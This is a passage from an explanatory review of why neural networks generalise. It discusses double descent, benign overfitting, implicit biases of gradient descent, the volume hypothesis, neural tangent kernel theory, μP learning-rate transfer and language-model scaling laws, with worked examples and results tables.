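Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues measured double descent on a language task in 2019. They trained transformers of many widths to translate German into English on either 4,000 or 18,000 sentences. As the width grew, the loss on new sentences fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak for 18,000 sentences came at a larger width, since fitting more sentences takes a larger model. At some intermediate widths, the transformers trained on more data translated worse.

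The peak matters less for the first training of a large language model. Such a model often sees about 20 word fragments for each of its weights, typically sees most of them only once, and comes nowhere near fitting them all exactly. The peak is more relevant to small translation systems, or to a large model trained further on a small collection of text.

### When fitting noise is harmless

The lost signal in the table came from treating all directions alike. Real data varies a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, which can let a model fit noise with little increase in test error. This is called benign overfitting, which the tutorial *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025) defines as reaching zero training loss on noisy labels while test error still approaches the best possible.

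Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out the conditions for linear regression in 2020. The input needs a few strong directions that carry the signal, far fewer than there are examples. It also needs a great many weak directions of similar size, far more than there are examples. Finally, the variance of all directions together has to be small compared with n times that of the strongest. With k strong directions and N weak ones, the noise then costs roughly

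σ²(k/n + n/N)

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten strong directions of variance 1 and a million weak directions of variance 0.00001. The formula gives 0.011σ². The weak directions have a total variance of 10, which multiplies the weights on the strong ones by 1,000/1,010, a reduction of about 1 per cent. The least-norm solution stores the noise in each label in the weak directions, where it hardly affects new examples, as in the linear classifier of Nagarajan and Kolter.

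If the weak directions are too few, or if their sizes fall off too quickly, the memorized noise affects predictions on new data. When the harm is moderate, researchers call the overfitting tempered. Image networks seem to overfit this way, since their test accuracy declines gradually as more of the training labels are random.

### The case for gradient descent

Gradient descent on a linear model is known to favor the least-norm solution. The argument for this does not apply to deep networks, because their weights multiply one another, but theorists have found several other kinds of solution that gradient descent favors.

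The usual loss for training a classifier is log(1 + e^−m) for an example with margin m. It never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after every training example is classified correctly. Each example contributes about e^−m to the gradient, so an example with margin 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with margin 10. When the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins matter, and the direction of the weights shifts until the smallest margin is as large as possible for weights of that length. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in 2018. The shift is extremely slow, and a network can keep changing long after it has fitted its data. In some tasks, test accuracy jumps only at that late stage, a phenomenon called grokking.

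Training also tends toward low-rank solutions, in which a table of numbers can be built from a few patterns. When training starts from small weights, it learns the strongest patterns first, as in word2vec. If a few patterns are enough to fit the data, training can stop before it adds the rest.

The third involves step size. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. A step of size η turns θ into (1 − ηλ)θ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, θ shrinks by half each time and changes sign. With λ = 25, it grows by half each time, so gradient descent moves away from the minimum. In general, gradient descent can settle only where the largest curvature, called the sharpness, is at most 2/η.

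Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that ordinary training reaches this limit. They trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them in every step to remove randomness. The sharpness rose to 2/η, then hovered there while the loss fluctuated but fell over time. They named this regime the edge of stability. It also appears in text models, including recurrent networks and transformers.

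Staying in flat regions can lead to simpler functions. Wu and colleagues fitted a network with 1,000 hidden units to 30 noisy points on a curve. A step size of 0.5 gave a function with few straight pieces, and smaller step sizes, down to 0.01, gave progressively more. They also report a proof for a simple two-layer linear model that must recover a hidden d-by-d table of rank r. The flattest fitting solutions recover the table exactly from a number of measurements proportional to r × d, far fewer than its d² entries.

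But flatness is an awkward explanation, because it is a property of the weights and not of the function they compute. Consider a network that predicts a·max(bx, 0), trained on x = 1 with label 1. The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function for every x, but their sharpness, a² + b², is 2 and about 100 respectively. Gradient descent with learning rate η = 0.1 can settle at the first and not at the second. Small changes in design can also affect whether the flattest networks generalise. In one problem, where the label is the exclusive-or of two bits, every flattest two-layer network without offsets generalises, but when the first layer has offsets, at least one of the flattest networks fails on all the unseen inputs.

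### The case for counting weights

The rival account starts from what a network computes before training. Seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions from them to a yes-or-no answer. If random weights made all these functions equally likely, there would be practically no chance that any two of 100 million random networks computed the same one.

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis reported in 2018 that networks with random weights produce some functions repeatedly, and that the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. They measured complexity by how well a method similar to the one in zip files compresses the function's list of 128 answers. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* repeats the count with 100 million draws of ten-layer networks and finds that the preference for simple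 functions weakens when the random weights are large. Most draws then produce complicated functions, because these greatly outnumber simple ones.

Counting weight settings shows where such a preference can come from. Take a network with 50 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, where each weight can have three values, one of them zero. It has 5,100 weights, leaving out offsets. Suppose three hidden units are enough to compute some function. If we set the outgoing weights of the other 97 to zero, their 4,850 incoming weights can take any value. Only the remaining 250 weights need particular values, so at least one in 3^250 settings computes this function. If a function needed every weight to have one exact value, only one setting in 3^5,100 would compute it.

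Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain how this affects generalisation by considering a search that draws random weights until they fit the training examples. If a single draw has probability p of computing the true function, the search takes at most about 1/p draws, so it in effect chooses from 1/p functions, however many the network could represent. For exact fits to n examples, the classical bound on the test error is then about ln(1/p)/n. With 10,000 examples, the bound for the simple function is 250 × ln 3 / 10,000, or under 3 per cent. Counting all 5,100 weights in place of the 250 would give 56 per cent.

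That argument requires weights with a limited set of values. With ordinary continuous weights, the settings that copy a small network exactly have zero volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, avoid this problem by letting every weight vary slightly around its copied value. They consider a network of width W and depth D, and data that a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain. Weights drawn uniformly at random from those that fit the data then have a test error of at most about wdWD/n, up to logarithms and constants. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million weights.

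Madhow and Wang also allow some labels to be wrong. If a share ε of them is wrong, the bound is about Wε. At width W = 1,000, the bound is informative only if well under one label in a thousand is wrong, and most real data has more errors than that.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the same kind of volume close to the best fit. Take the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ, and λ is the learning coefficient. (It is unrelated to the curvature λ above.) Here are three losses with two weights, each between −1 and 1, for ε = 0.0001:

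| Loss | Shape of the low-loss region | Share of all settings | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | a small disc | 0.008% | 1 |
| w₁² | a strip | 1% | ½ |
| w₁²w₂² | a cross | 5.6% | ½ (with a logarithmic factor) |

In an ordinary model where each of d weights matters separately, λ is d/2. Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner, which draws weights according to how well they explain the data, reaches a test loss about λ/n above the best possible. A network with a million weights and a λ of 1,000 would therefore generalise like an ordinary model with 2,000 weights. The crossing point in the third loss matters most here because it shows that a large volume doesn't require a wide flat valley. The introductory essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* argues that generalisation "is not just a question of broad basins". However, the theorem applies to Bayesian learners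 with a lot of data, and researchers dispute whether gradient descent behaves like one.

In 2021, Chris Mingard and colleagues compared how often gradient descent finds a given function with how often randomly sampling weights that fit the training data would find it. They argued that the two frequencies are close. Pakman and colleagues object that the estimates for random sampling rely on approximations that hold for infinitely wide networks.

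This account has several versions that are easy to confuse. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes the general claim that, apart from the loss, the volume of a neighbourhood of weights mostly determines which networks training produces. Most experiments test the version in which good solutions take up much more of the volume of weights that fit the training data than bad solutions do. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that each good region can still be small, as long as there are many of them.

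### Guessing weights until they fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested the volume account directly, without using gradient descent. They drew all the weights of LeNet, a small image network, at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them until the network got every training example right. LeNet had over 10,000 weights, and the training sets had between 2 and 32 images from two classes. The network could fit all the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong.

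The guessed networks did about as well on test images as those trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training method is secondary. But they compared only networks whose training loss was similar after rescaling the weights. In slides from a talk on the work, they acknowledge that SGD would look much better without grouping networks by loss, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

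Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, then found a problem with the initial weights of the trained networks. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for such a network and make its outputs large, so as soon as it gets an example right, the loss is almost zero, the gradient vanishes and training practically stops. For 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, they made 2,000 networks by SGD and 2,000 by guessing. SGD from the large weights averaged 83.6 per cent on the test images, and guessing averaged 82.8. When SGD started from weights of the standard, smaller size, it averaged 96.3 per cent. The accuracy of guessing did not change, because the scale of a layer does not affect which class the network predicts.

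They also ran SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all the examples, and test accuracy rose in almost every case. So good solutions made up only a small part of the weight settings that fit the examples. Making networks wider improved test accuracy with SGD but not with guessing. Adding depth lowered accuracy with guessing, and either lowered it or left it unchanged with SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

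Random guessing is impractical beyond such tiny tasks. A random yes-or-no function fits 16 examples once in 65,536 tries and 32 examples once in about four billion. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the volumes with a method from molecular physics. On four tasks with much more data, the typical low-loss network generalized at least as well as networks trained with SGD. One of these tasks uses text, but only strings of symbols from which the network predicts a property of a polymer. The 2026 journal version reports a larger advantage in narrower networks.

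Pakman and colleagues suspected that the two results differ because of the amount of data, so they tested amounts in between. They used image networks in which every weight is +1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 weights, so it has 2^75,958 possible settings. The Wang–Landau method, again from physics, estimates how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. A program moves through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. Each time it visits a combination, it raises the estimate for it, and it tends to reject moves to combinations with high estimates. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are right. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

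The table covers the smallest network. It compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images with the test accuracy from gradient descent. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes, each with ten classes. The last column is the guessed network's error rate divided by the trained network's, calculated from the accuracies.

| Dataset and training images | Random fitting weights | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
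|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The gap in points shrinks as the data grow, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce. On the clothes, this looks right whether one compares the gap in points or the ratio of errors. On the digits, it depends on the measure, since the random networks went from making 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones to 2.2 times as many. The same happened with a deeper network and a wider one. The experiment was also small, with binary weights and at most 600 images.

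Still, 75 per cent accuracy on ten classes is far above the 10 per cent expected by chance. The architecture alone favours solutions that generalise, and gradient descent adds to this bias in all these comparisons.

How much gradient descent adds may depend on the shape of the network. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved this for matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of weight tables and has to recover a hidden low-rank table from a few measurements. They compared gradient descent with guessing, which means drawing random weights until some fit the measurements. As the tables get wider, guessing becomes no better than drawing weights once and ignoring the data, because the entries of a wide random product behave like independent random numbers and the measured part gives no information about the rest.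 As more tables are multiplied together, guessing improves until it is perfect, because long random products are dominated by a few patterns. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. The theorem for depth assumes a model without nonlinear functions, and the image experiments gave conflicting results about both width and depth.

None of these experiments used natural language. The closest evidence for language models comes from after the main training. Researchers can make many randomly altered copies of a large pretrained model, keep the few that do best on a task, and combine their answers by voting. The result is competitive with standard methods of further training. Good solutions are evidently common near the pretrained weights, but gradient descent had to find those weights first.

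Pakman and colleagues also think that an explanation should go beyond volume. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test data, so saying that good solutions fill most of the space nearly restates the fact that networks generalise. A preference for simple functions is a property of the network alone, and it helps only when the task has a simple answer.

### When the simplest fit is the wrong one

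In the first example, suppose the label is five times the first feature, and the second feature only happens to accompany it in training. The correct weights are (5, 0). Gradient descent still ends at (1, 2), and four fifths of the model's prediction comes from the accidental feature, because that feature is larger. On the input (1, 0), where the second feature is absent, the model predicts 1 instead of 5, and the version with squared weights predicts almost 0. More copies of the same training example would not help, because both solutions already fit it perfectly.

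Harshay Shah and colleagues showed the same thing in image networks in 2020. They made each image by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, so that either half was enough to give the label. The trained networks used only the digit. When the experimenters replaced the digits at random, accuracy fell to about chance, but replacing the photographs made almost no difference. Once a network has used the easy cue to remove most of the training error, little gradient is left for learning the other cue.

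The image captioners that named absent objects also learned the easier cue first. Language models learn such cues in reading and reasoning tests too. This failure is hard to detect with held-out examples from the same source, because the cue still works on them.

### No agreed measure of simplicity

The dispute is about a preference for simple solutions, but nearly every result so far uses a different measure of simplicity. The measures include the length of the weights, the sum of their sizes, the margin, the rank, the flatness, the number of straight pieces, the compressed length of the list of answers and the size of the smallest network. These measures can favor different solutions. In the first example, (1, 2) is the shortest solution, but (0, 2.5) uses the fewest features.

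Measures of simplicity can disagree widely. The function that outputs "yes" when an odd number of its seven inputs are "yes" can be computed by a one-line program or a circuit with a handful of gates. Written as a list of alternatives, each specifying a combination of inputs, it needs 64 entries, the most that any function of seven inputs needs. Depending on the measure, the function is either about as simple as possible or as complicated as possible, so the theory that networks prefer simple functions makes opposite predictions about it.

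Some theorists are trying to prove that the measures are equivalent. Jacot showed in 2025 that the norm of a network's weights is equivalent, in a certain sense, to the size of a circuit of yes-or-no gates. Mingard and colleagues proved a link to the list of alternatives for two-layer networks whose weights take three values. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reviews both results and connects the norm with the length of the shortest program, known as Kolmogorov complexity. The minimum norm is that of the smallest weights that could compute a function, and training may not reach them. It is also hard to use as a measure, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every function. For a translation system, researchers have to use the compressed size of its trained weights instead, which gives only an upper bound on the function's complexity.

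## Theories of very wide networks

For most networks, researchers can find out which solution training will produce only by running it. If every layer has enough units, theorists can calculate the function that gradient descent will reach. A single random unit is unpredictable, but the average over a million of them is almost the same for every random start. Simon and colleagues compare this to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which still describes real gas in a finite container.

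### A network that is linear in its weights

Suppose training moves the weights from θ₀ to θ, and they do not move far. A straight-line approximation then describes the output:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) is the gradient of the output for input x, not of the loss. Theorists call the right-hand side the linearised network. It is linear in the weights, like the model with two weights and one example, but it can still be a complicated nonlinear function of x. The entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) serve as its features.

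Let r_j be the error on training example j, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. One small gradient step moves the weights by −η Σ_j r_j ∇f(x_j; θ₀). The output for example i therefore changes by −η Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) r_j, where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, in 2018. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the answer for x. With very small steps, the errors follow r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0), where K is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples.

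Two examples might have K = 2 for each example paired with itself and K = 1 for the two together. If their errors are equal, both shrink in proportion to e^(−3t), and 5 per cent of the error is left after one unit of time. If the errors are equal and opposite, they shrink in proportion to e^(−t), and 37 per cent is left after the same time. As long as every eigenvalue of the table is positive, the training error goes to zero. Training also ends at the fit that moves the weights least, the same least-norm preference that linear models have.

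Width keeps the weights close to their starting values. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of m units, divided by √m so that a random network's output stays about the same size at any width. To raise the output by 1, each of the m output weights needs to move only about 1/√m, because each move adds about 1/m to the output. With 10,000 units, a weight that started at a typical size of 1 moves by about 0.01.

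The full proof has to avoid a circular argument, as Zhao explains. The errors are sure to shrink only if the kernel K stays nearly constant, and K stays nearly constant only if the errors shrink before the weights have moved far. Theorists avoid the circularity by assuming that K is stable for a short time and showing that the weights then move even less than the assumption allows.

### From the kernel to the test error

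The kernel also has patterns over all possible inputs, much as the table M* has patterns over the vocabulary. Let λ_i be the eigenvalue of pattern i, and let v_i² be the part of the target function's variance that lies in that pattern. For n training examples, first find the number κ that satisfies

Σ λ_i / (λ_i + κ) = n

Training then learns a share L_i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ) of each pattern, and the expected squared error on new examples is about

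(Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i² + σ²) / (1 − Σ L_i² / n)

where σ² is again the variance of the label noise. Several groups derived versions of this result between 2020 and 2023.

The shares add up to n, so training on a hundred examples can fully learn at most a hundred patterns, and it learns a larger share of those with larger eigenvalues. Suppose ten patterns have eigenvalue 1, a thousand have eigenvalue 0.001, and there are 100 examples without noise. Then κ is about 0.010, and training learns 99 per cent of each strong pattern and 9 per cent of each weak one. The error is about 0.0001 of the target's variance if the target consists of strong patterns, and 1.01 times its variance if it consists of weak ones, which is slightly worse than always predicting zero. With equal eigenvalues, the formula also reproduces the second descent in the earlier table on double descent.

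Simon and colleagues report close agreement between predicted and measured test error for networks in the linearised regime. Ordinary networks tend to be more accurate than their kernels. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel of an infinitely wide image network, and on CIFAR-10 it was about six percentage points less accurate than the corresponding finite network.

### Lazy and rich training

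The formula works only because the kernel is fixed, which means that the network's internal numbers for a given input hardly change during training. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues named this lazy training. It would severely limit a model of language, because a lazy word2vec would leave "France" near its random starting vector instead of moving it towards "Austria". In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu calculated the infinite-width limit of word2vec, both with a fixed kernel and with a different scaling that lets features change. The infinite-width version that learned features did better than both the kernel version and finite-width word2vec, though the finite networks approached it as their width grew.

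The other scaling divides the output by m instead of √m. Each weight then contributes so little that every weight must move by about 1, as much as its own size, to raise the output by 1. The network has to reorganise its features to learn anything, so this is called rich training. At infinite width the random network starts as the zero function, because a sum of m random terms of size 1/m is only about 1/√m. Instead of following single units, theorists describe the whole population by a probability distribution that shifts during training, which is why they call these mean-field limits. The equations usually have to be solved numerically.

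Finite networks show the same contrast. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat's group in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher with three hidden units. The student has 200 units and computes

f(x) = (α/200) Σ a_i max(w_i · x, 0)

for inputs x of two numbers, so each unit's weights w_i can be drawn as an arrow on a page. With α = 0.1, the arrows grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, they hardly move, although the loss still falls. Dividing by √200 would correspond to α ≈ 14, so the lazy student sits at about twice that scale.

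The relative starting sizes of the layers matter, as well as the overall size of the output. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives exact solutions for the training of two-layer linear networks, including cases in which one layer starts larger than the other. With a single weight in each layer, the network computes w₂w₁x, and its kernel (for x = 1) is w₁² + w₂². Gradient descent with tiny steps keeps λ = w₂² − w₁² constant, so the kernel equals √(4p² + λ²) throughout training, where p = w₂w₁ is what the network has learned so far.

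If the layers start equal, λ is zero and the kernel grows a hundredfold as p goes from 0.01 to 1. When λ = 10, the kernel grows only from 10 to 10.2 over the same range, so training is lazy. Dominé and colleagues also prove that a common way of choosing random starting weights approaches this kind of imbalance as the network gets wider.

### The price of a fixed kernel

The kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them, so it treats all input directions alike and gives all patterns of the same degree about the same eigenvalue. With d = 100 inputs there are 171,700 different products of three inputs, such as x₁x₂x₃ or x₁²x₅. Kernel regression needs enough examples to fit the coefficients of all of them, even if the target uses only one. Learning a polynomial of degree k therefore takes on the order of d^k examples. For d = 100 and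 k = 3 that is 10⁶, ignoring a constant factor of about six.

Trained features help when the target depends on only a few directions. Alex Damian and colleagues proved in 2022 that gradient descent on a two-layer network can find those directions and then fit the polynomial within them. For a polynomial of degree k that depends on r directions among d inputs, it needs on the order of d²r + dr^k examples. For a cubic in one direction with 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 examples instead of a million. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a target whose average curvature along the relevant directions is not zero. Trained features don't reduce the number of examples needed for a cubic that mixes all 171,700 products with unrelated coefficients, because the data must determine every coefficient.

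### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The main practical use of the theory of the rich limit has been choosing learning rates, the step sizes η of gradient descent. Engineers usually find a good rate by trying several, which is too expensive for a model they can afford to train only once.

Most language models are trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of its gradient. A hidden unit adds up n inputs, where n is the network's width, so if all its weights move in a helpful direction, its value changes by about nη. To keep this change the same size as the network gets wider, η must shrink as 1/n. But a word embedding is looked up rather than summed, so its entries change by about η at any width. If the whole network uses the small rate that the hidden units need, the embeddings of a wide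 model hardly learn.

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, scales each part of the network separately so that all parts change at a speed that does not depend on width. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) describes μP as four changes to standard practice. In the table, d is the length of the lists that attention compares.

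| Setting | Standard | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the embeddings | falls as 1/n | constant |
| Learning rate of the normalisation layers, which rescale each list of numbers | falls as 1/n | constant |
| Starting variance of the last layer | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Divisor of the attention scores | √d | d |

Each attention score is the dot product of two lists of d numbers. The score is typically about √d in size when the lists are unrelated and about d when they are aligned, and training aligns them.

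Yang, Hu and colleagues tested the method in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) by searching for good settings on a small model and copying them to a large one.

| Task | Small model | Large model | Result with copied settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 4 million weights | 40 million | BLEU 35.33 | 35.00 when tuned directly with equal computation |
| English–German translation | 15 million | 211 million | BLEU 26.34 | training diverged when tuned directly |
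| BERT-large, a model that fills in missing words | 13 million | 350 million | loss 1.683 | 1.731 with published settings |
| GPT-3 design | 40 million | 6.7 billion | loss 1.98 | 2.03 with original settings |

The translation scores are medians over repeated searches. The translation software's default settings, which its developers had probably tuned heavily, scored slightly higher, at 35.40 and 26.40. Copying settings without μP made training diverge in both translation tests and in the BERT test.

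For the GPT-3 design, the search used 7 per cent as much computation as the final training run. This result is the most impressive but the least well controlled, because the comparison model handled word positions differently by mistake and also used lower numerical precision. The model with the copied settings did worse on one test, guessing the last word of a passage after seeing a few examples (74.7 per cent against 77.1).

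These results don't show that the copied learning rate was the best one for the large model. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) tested this by trying several rates at every size. For models of 2 million, 40 million, 600 million and 10 billion weights, the best of three rates was always 1/64. With a finer grid, the best rate drifted slightly. In other experiments, the best rate for the smallest model did not carry over to larger ones when the normalisation layers had trainable weights, when attention kept the standard divisor, or when training used the usual form of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

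*u-μP* (2024) attributes part of the original success to the experimental set-up. The small language models in *Tensor Programs V* were trained on the same text many times and overfitted, which made transfer look "misleadingly good". Under ordinary training conditions, the best learning rate changed with width until the researchers removed the trainable normalisation weights and changed the weight decay. With changes like these, the method seems sound. In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), the best learning rate for a model with 0.24 billion weights was also the best at 8.02 billion, which was not the case under standard scaling.

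### How much of this needed the theory?

*Tensor Programs V* argues that μP is the only scaling that allows transfer across widths. Katie Everett and colleagues disputed this in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024). They gave each of three scalings its own theoretically motivated learning rate for every layer and measured how the best overall rate changed with width. The best rate was proportional to the width raised to the power −0.05 for the standard scaling, −0.02 for the NTK scaling and −0.06 for μP. At a power of −0.05, the rate falls by only 13 per cent when the width grows sixteenfold. In *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025), the learning rate also transferred under a simplified scheme with no guarantee of feature learning.

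Kalra and Barkeshli tried all 16 combinations of the four changes in models with up to about a billion weights. Standard scaling gave noisy, unstable results, and a simple formula for the loss fitted them about three times worse than the μP results. Making the embedding learning rate constant removed nearly all of this difference by itself. The other three changes therefore contributed little, and the important one can be justified just by noting that an embedding is a lookup rather than a sum.

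They also list assumptions behind μP that fail in practice. One is that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows without limit, whereas real models train for many more steps than they have units in a layer. Another is that the amount of data stays fixed, although engineers normally increase it with the size of the model.

At larger scale, μP has lost to a fitted formula. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with between 550 million and 3 billion weights and fitted the best single learning rate as

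η = 38.46 × N^(−0.222) × D^(−0.351)

where N is the number of weights and D the number of word fragments in the training data. Doubling the data thus lowers the rate by about 22 per cent. They then trained a model of 12 billion weights on 500 billion fragments, and the formula's rate gave clearly better results on knowledge tests in English and Chinese than settings copied with μP. Tuning the embeddings separately gained them nothing.

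That last finding is closer to Kalra and Barkeshli's results than it seems, because they too found that the best loss under standard scaling was only slightly worse than under μP. The advantage of μP was predictability, which Zhou and colleagues got instead by doing runs at several sizes.

Learning rate transfer, in which the best learning rate for a small model also works for a wider one, is hard to explain. If the small model were wide enough to behave like an infinitely wide one, the large model would learn the same function and there would be no need to train it. The best learning rate must therefore stop changing at a width where further widening still reduces the network's errors, and *Tensor Programs V* does not explain why. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Soufiane Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer across widths, which covers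 linear networks.

### Depth, attention and fine-tuning

Theorists have since taken limits in other directions, such as depth. Each layer of a transformer adds a change to every number in a list, and the numbers grow without bound as layers are added unless the changes are scaled down. If 100 layers make unrelated changes, scaling each by 1/√100 keeps the total about the size of a single unscaled change. If the changes all point the same way, the factor has to be 1/100. As depth increases, the first scaling leads to a limit in which the list varies randomly from layer to layer, and the second leads to one in which it changes smoothly.

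In *Don't be lazy* (2025), Nolan Dey and colleagues compared the 1/depth and square-root rules with plain μP. The 1/depth rule reached the same loss as plain μP with 11.8 per cent less computation in a 32-layer model and 34.4 per cent less in a 179-layer model. The square-root rule did worse than plain μP in both models. Simon and colleagues still consider it unclear which limit is more important to study. Attention can also grow in several ways at once, with more heads (parallel copies of the attention operation), larger heads or longer passages. How these limits interact is also unsettled.

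Lazy training may be a fair description of fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained language model for some task. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning happens in a nearly linear regime. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats regularised fine-tuning as regression with the NTK at the pretrained weights, and proves a bound on the training error that depends on the kernel's eigenvalues. This fits the finding that good solutions are common close to the pretrained weights. The kernel is useful here because pretraining has already shaped the features, which the theory takes as given.

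All this work assumes that a real network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet made it precise. It would be false if being small gave networks some general benefit that engineers could not get in any other way.

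One test in its favour used transformers with four layers and widths from 256 to 32,768, trained with the same settings. Wider models matched or beat narrower ones at nearly every point in training, although there was only one run at each width. However, an infinitely wide network can fit all of a fixed dataset, so theorists who want to explain how error falls with size have to let the data grow along with the model.

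No version of the theory yet predicts which language tasks a model will fail. The test-error formula requires knowing the kernel's patterns over all the text a model might be given, and how the task divides among them. Nobody knows these for a pretrained transformer, whose kernel changed throughout training. μP gives a learning rate but no information about particular mistakes. The formula also gives only the average error on new text like the training text, so it would cover typing errors no better than the generalisation bounds do.

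## Why errors fall predictably with more data and larger models

Researchers can measure how fast a language model improves as it grows, though theories of very wide networks do not give that rate. Over wide ranges, a model's loss falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of training text or the computation used in training. Researchers call these relations scaling laws and use them to forecast a large model's loss from the losses of small ones. Simon and colleagues compare them to Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits for decades before Newton explained them.

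### Measuring the exponents

In a power law L = c / N^α, doubling N multiplies L by 2^−α, so a larger exponent α means faster improvement. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured such exponents for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on subsets of each dataset, doubling the subset size each time, and searched for the best model size at each step. Older theories predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but the measured values lay between 0.07 and 0.35. For German-to-English translation the exponent was 0.128, so halving the error takes about 225 times as much text, compared with four times as much for an exponent of 0.5. Better architectures lowered the error at every size but left the exponent unchanged.

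Transformers followed the same pattern over a much wider range. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion word fragments and fitted

L = (N_c / N)^0.076 when text is plentiful, and L = (D_c / D)^0.095 when text is scarce

where N is the number of weights, D the number of fragments, and N_c and D_c are constants. Each doubling of the weights lowers the loss by about 5 per cent. The network's shape hardly mattered, since a model with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. On books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in much the same way. Books and Wikipedia are still ordinary prose, though, so the penalty for text full of typing errors need not be constant.

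Their fits also implied that an engineer with ten times the computation should train a model with about 5.4 times the weights on 1.9 times the text. After training over 400 models, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues recommended instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that weights and text grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, with the same computation as an earlier model of 280 billion weights but on four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to causes such as the computation in the last layer, which the earlier fits left out, and training settings that did not suit small models.

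The exponents changed too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructs part of the data behind Hoffmann's fit and finds that the published formula describes it poorly.

| Fit | Exponent for text | Exponent for weights | Does the formula include a floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.076 | No |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.34 | Yes |
| *Chinchilla Scaling*, same models | 0.37 | 0.35 | Yes |

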